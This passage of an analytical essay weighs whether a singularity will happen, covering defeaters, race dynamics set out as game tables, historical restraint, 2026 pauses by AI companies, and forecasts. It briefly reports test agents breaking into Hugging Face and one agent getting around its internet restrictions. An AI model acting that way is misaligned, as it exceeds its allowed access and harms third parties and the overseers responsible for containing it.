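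A partial success may stall research more than a complete failure would. Petrol engines kept steam engines out of the market because they were good enough to sell. Similarly, AI that stopped just short of the best human researchers could earn trillions of dollars a year, which would give its owners every reason to keep refining it. Nobody would see a crisis, and the best engineers would be well paid to make the existing method cheaper.

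Still, trying alternatives costs little compared with running the main method. The four largest spenders on data centres expect to invest over $700 billion in 2026. One percent of that is almost five times what DARPA, the American defence research agency, committed in 2018 to a whole programme on new electronics. Companies that earned so much from AI could easily afford some long shots, and a profitable but limited machine could help look for a better method. It would also be valuable to university groups that no company funds.

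To prevent superhuman AI for good, a trap would have to last much longer than the roughly three decades that neural networks spent waiting for wide acceptance, because Chalmers's schedule allows centuries. Drago mentions a precedent for a gap of about that length. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. But the skill had probably belonged to a few workshops and disappeared with them. Today's methods exist in millions of copies, in dozens of countries, so a similar loss would require research to collapse almost everywhere or governments to end it deliberately.

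## Could people stop it, and how probable is it?

Researchers might have the knowledge and money to build superhuman AI but decide against it, or a government might forbid it. This political part of premise 5 is hard to judge because it depends on what people will choose.

Chalmers calls such choices motivational defeaters, as opposed to situational defeaters such as a nuclear war that destroys the chip factories. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any.

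Chalmers deliberately defines "defeater" narrowly. If a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, then "there will be a singularity, absent defeaters" would mean only that it will happen unless it doesn't. In his sense, diminishing returns don't count as a defeater, because they would mean that the machines never had the capacity. The narrow definition makes his conclusion a claim that could be false, and so one worth arguing about. But the conclusion is still conditional, so it could be true even if no singularity ever happens, just as "this glass will break if someone drops it" can be true of a glass that nobody drops. Chalmers says that considerations internal to AI can't rule defeaters out.

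The machines themselves might also stop the process. Chalmers suggests that machines more intelligent than people might not create successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they concluded that successors weren't in their interest. A believer in the singularity can reply that one machine that greatly values creating better ones would be enough to continue the process. Chalmers thinks this may be correct if such a machine comes first. If it comes later, the earlier machines might restrain it.

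### Why rivals keep going

Vinge argued that a country which bans the work only lets someone else get there first. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the US government wouldn't try to prevent superhuman AI, since that would make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

A simple game shows how the argument works. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to stop or continue. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, in arbitrary points.

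| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A continues | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by stopping and 5 by continuing, because it then has the market to itself. If B continues, A gets nothing by stopping and 2 by continuing. Continuing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So in this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both continue and get 2, although they would each get 4 if both stopped.

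The result depends on the numbers, and fear of a disaster can change them. Suppose each developer that continues adds 5 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost both of them 30 points. Each decision to continue then costs both developers 1.5 points on average:

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 4 | −1.5, 3.5 |
| A continues | 3.5, −1.5 | −1, −1 |

A now does better by making the same choice as B. With these numbers, A should stop if it thinks B is more likely than not to stop too. If each developer added 10 percentage points of risk instead of 5, stopping would be better whatever the other did.

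Verification can make stopping worthwhile even for developers who fear nothing. Suppose the points in the first table build up evenly over a year, and inspectors discover a secret restart after three months, at which point the other developer restarts too. The developer that cheated gets points at a yearly rate of 5 for three months and 2 for the other nine, for a total of 2.75, which is less than the 4 it would have got by stopping. Cheating beats stopping only if it stays hidden for more than eight months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls giving evaluators employee-like access to each company the key step for verifying any agreement on pace.

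Governments can also change the payoffs directly. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation shapes what markets reward. In the first table, a fine of 3 points for continuing would make stopping the better choice in every case. But a government can fine only developers within its reach, and as Sutton says, no organisation speaks for humanity as a whole.

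Stopping also gets harder with more developers. If ten developers make an agreement and each has an independent 90% chance of keeping it, the chance that all ten comply is only about 35%. Competition is therefore a good reason to expect rivals to continue as long as they benefit from doing so, can't check on one another and don't greatly fear the result. People can change all three conditions, though they often fail to.

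### Cloning, Concorde and the hydrogen bomb

Societies have held back some technologies. In 1996, scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies, and nobody has produced evidence of a cloned person since, although a laboratory in Shanghai announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, so trying to clone people would have meant many failed pregnancies and probably some very sick children. Few people wanted it, since infertile couples had other treatments. Countries also lost almost nothing by refraining, because a clone would take twenty years to grow up and would have no special abilities as an adult.

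Supersonic passenger flight is a less clear case of restraint. The US Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Britain and France built Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary airliner, so the ban held back a product that was already struggling. Air forces kept their supersonic fighters because a slower fighter could lose a battle. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the regulator to repeal the ban on civil flights.

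Nobody managed to stop the development of the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government against a crash programme to build one. But the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. Many people on both sides feared a disaster, but neither side could see what the other was doing, and each thought the worst outcome was to be without the bomb when the other had it (the zero in the first table).

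The two countries did agree on limits where they could check them. The test-ban treaty of 1963 covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes.

The main difference between these cases is how much a country loses if it refrains and its rivals don't. By that measure AI is much closer to the hydrogen bomb than to cloning, since it earns companies tens of billions of dollars a year and armies want it too. But AI may be easier to restrain than the hydrogen bomb, which mainly threatens the enemy, because a machine that nobody can control would also threaten its owner. If developers came to believe this, they would be in the situation shown in the second table.

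Large training runs would be fairly easy to detect at first, because a data centre that draws nearly a gigawatt is difficult to hide. Detection would become harder as algorithms improved. If they kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a project that needs a gigawatt today would need about 4 megawatts in five years, which is less than many factories use. A ban on large training runs would slow down work on algorithms, but a lasting ban would have to restrict that work directly as well as the data centres.

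### The pauses of 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories did. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded a new AI company the same year. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available.

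OpenAI paused some training in 2026. In July, a swarm of agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said that the pause in one type of training lasted two weeks and that it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.

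OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models again in September, after further breaches. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* says that in one breach, an agent got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Webtekno, it was still unclear at the end of November whether the pause had ended. By then ARC Prize had published results for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2, though OpenAI may have trained it before the pause.

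Amodei published his first essay on the subject in September. Its title echoes "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that he links to. He argued for slowing down because, since the summer, AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably, and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a misaligned swarm could do. Besides the evaluators, he wanted democratic countries to agree on limits and then seek agreement with China. He did not want to halt progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it wouldn't overtake the United States because of a slowdown.

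His rivals were sympathetic. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* cites a report that Altman told OpenAI's staff he was open to slowing down but worried that competitors wouldn't coordinate. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed the essay but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. That wouldn't prevent superhuman AI, because companies could still build it without releasing it.

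The two most important governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Later in September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold further talks. Both steps make agreement on limits a little easier, but neither limits what anyone may build.

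On 30 November, Amodei (2026) described stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He proposed slowing AI development instead. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. He wants the wait to be required by law because one company ignoring a voluntary rule could endanger the public.

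Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days fits the first table, because waiting hurts a company less if its rivals have to wait too. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial". Diario TI says he presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

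Six weeks is a long time in a commercial race, but a delay of that length makes little difference to whether superhuman AI ever arrives. If a new generation of models takes six months, ten generations take five years. Delaying each generation by 14 days would add less than five months, and delaying each by 90 days would add about two and a half years.

The longer wait could matter a great deal for a singularity. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling of software efficiency takes only about two weeks. If every generation had to wait 90 days before it could work on the next, at most about four generations could appear each year, however fast the artificial researchers were. Progress could still accelerate if each generation brought a bigger improvement than the last.

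OpenAI published an essay on the same day as Amodei's second. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI proposes limits on how intelligent machines may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Such limits might permit superhuman AI and still forbid a singularity. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but Webtekno reports that its chief scientist admits the measure is hard to compare between laboratories. The essay also doesn't propose anyone to enforce the limits.

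Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. If the bill passed and the authorities enforced it, it would stop American companies from building such AI, but not companies elsewhere.

The simplest form of the competition argument is wrong, because companies sometimes stop when their rivals don't. OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position. But these pauses lasted only weeks, the companies meant to start again, and rivals didn't have to agree to anything. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's strategy of leading by example makes the race worse, since a company has to stay near the front to set an example, and others then race to keep up. The record of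 2026 is good evidence that people can delay AI, but very weak evidence on whether they could stop it for good.

### Given enough time

Someone who accepts all these delays can still argue that somebody will eventually build superhuman AI. Suppose the chance is 2% in any year in which nobody has yet built it. The chance that nobody has built it after n years is then 0.98ⁿ, so the chance that somebody has is 87% within a century and 98% within two, and it approaches 100% as n grows.

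Temporary obstacles hardly affect this reasoning. If wars, crashes and pauses stopped all research in half of the years, the probability of a singularity within a century would fall to 64%, but over longer periods it would still approach certainty.

The possibility of a permanent halt, however, limits the probability of success no matter how much time passes. Suppose each year also brings a 1% chance of an event that ends the research forever. Eventually either the research succeeds or the halt occurs, and success is twice as likely to come first. The probability of success is about 63% after a century and levels off at two thirds.

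Few events could end research forever. Human extinction would, but a ban would do so only if it survived every later change of government. If a ban had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a century. Chalmers suggests that machines might enforce a ban for longer than people can, but machines capable of that might already be superhuman.

The greater weakness is the assumption that success is possible and that its yearly chance stays at 2%. If the chance instead started at 2% and halved every ten years, as researchers ran out of promising ideas, the total probability of success would never exceed about 33%, however long they went on trying.

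There may also be no feasible method. Suppose we think there is an 80% chance that the yearly chance of success is 2%, and a 20% chance that it's zero. The eventual probability is then 80%, not 100%. If a century passed without success, we should reduce our confidence that a method exists from 80% to about 35%. Unlimited time only helps if premises 2 and 3 are true, so it can't support them.

### Multiplying the premises

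A singularity by the route described here requires all five premises to be true. If each has a probability of 90% and they are independent, the probability of all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 80% each, it is about 33%. Superhuman AI doesn't require premise 4, and the probability of the other four premises at 90% each is about 66%.

The premises aren't really independent. If each of the five has a 90% probability, the probability that all are true can be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how they are related. It is 90% if they are all true or all false together, and 50% if no two can be false together.

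Some of the premises make others more likely. A method that can learn whatever people learn can probably go further, so premise 3 is more likely if premise 2 is true. Success also attracts investors, which makes a shortage of money less likely. But premise 4 makes the political part of premise 5 less likely, because people are more likely to intervene if they see AI progress accelerating. This acceleration was Amodei's first reason for wanting to slow down.

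Routes other than machine learning make a singularity more probable. Suppose there is an independent 30% chance that one of them, such as brain emulation, could produce superhuman machines even if premise 1, 2 or 3 fails. The gains would still have to compound without being stopped, so premises 4 and 5 would still apply. The probability of a singularity then rises from 59% to about 66%.

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead if people divide a premise too finely. If they split premise 5 into its physical, economic, historical and political parts and gave each part 90% out of habit, the premise would fall to 66% without any new evidence. Each part should have a higher probability than the whole premise.

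The 90% figure is high for premise 4. Tadepalli's model produced an explosion in only 49% of cases, and it left out the compute needed for experiments. If premise 4 has a probability of 50% and each of the others 90%, the probability of a singularity is about 33%.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters have given dates for several different kinds of advanced AI, though newspapers often report these as predictions of the same event. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Grace and colleagues published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in April and May 2026 from a panel of experts and from superforecasters,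 people with excellent records of prediction. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make a forecast, and its figures here are from July 2026.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2116 |
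| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agree that a machine exists that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, does well in a school mathematics exam and a language test, and learns an old video game | Median of August 2028 |
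| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system passes a longer and harder Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | Median of October 2032 |

The two answers in the AI Impacts survey hardly seem consistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, yet the researchers' answers were 69 years apart. If a change of wording can make that much difference, none of these dates deserves much confidence.

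For the question about tasks, AI Impacts also told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. This assumption rules out many of the defeaters, so the 2047 date is closer to a forecast about premises 2 and 3 than about premise 5.

The Forecasting Research Institute's date is conditional too. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply a roughly 40% chance that such a machine will exist by 2050. The experts may be too cautious. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The Metaculus dates are earlier mainly because its tests are easier. A system could pass all of those tests and still be unable to run a hospital or a research group.

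All five forecasts are about machines that match or exceed people at some range of work, not about an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts came closest to asking about one. It asked some of the researchers about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. A majority thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly correct. Those odds are surprisingly high for such a dramatic change, but they are far from inevitability, and the argument assumes that AI will do nearly all research.
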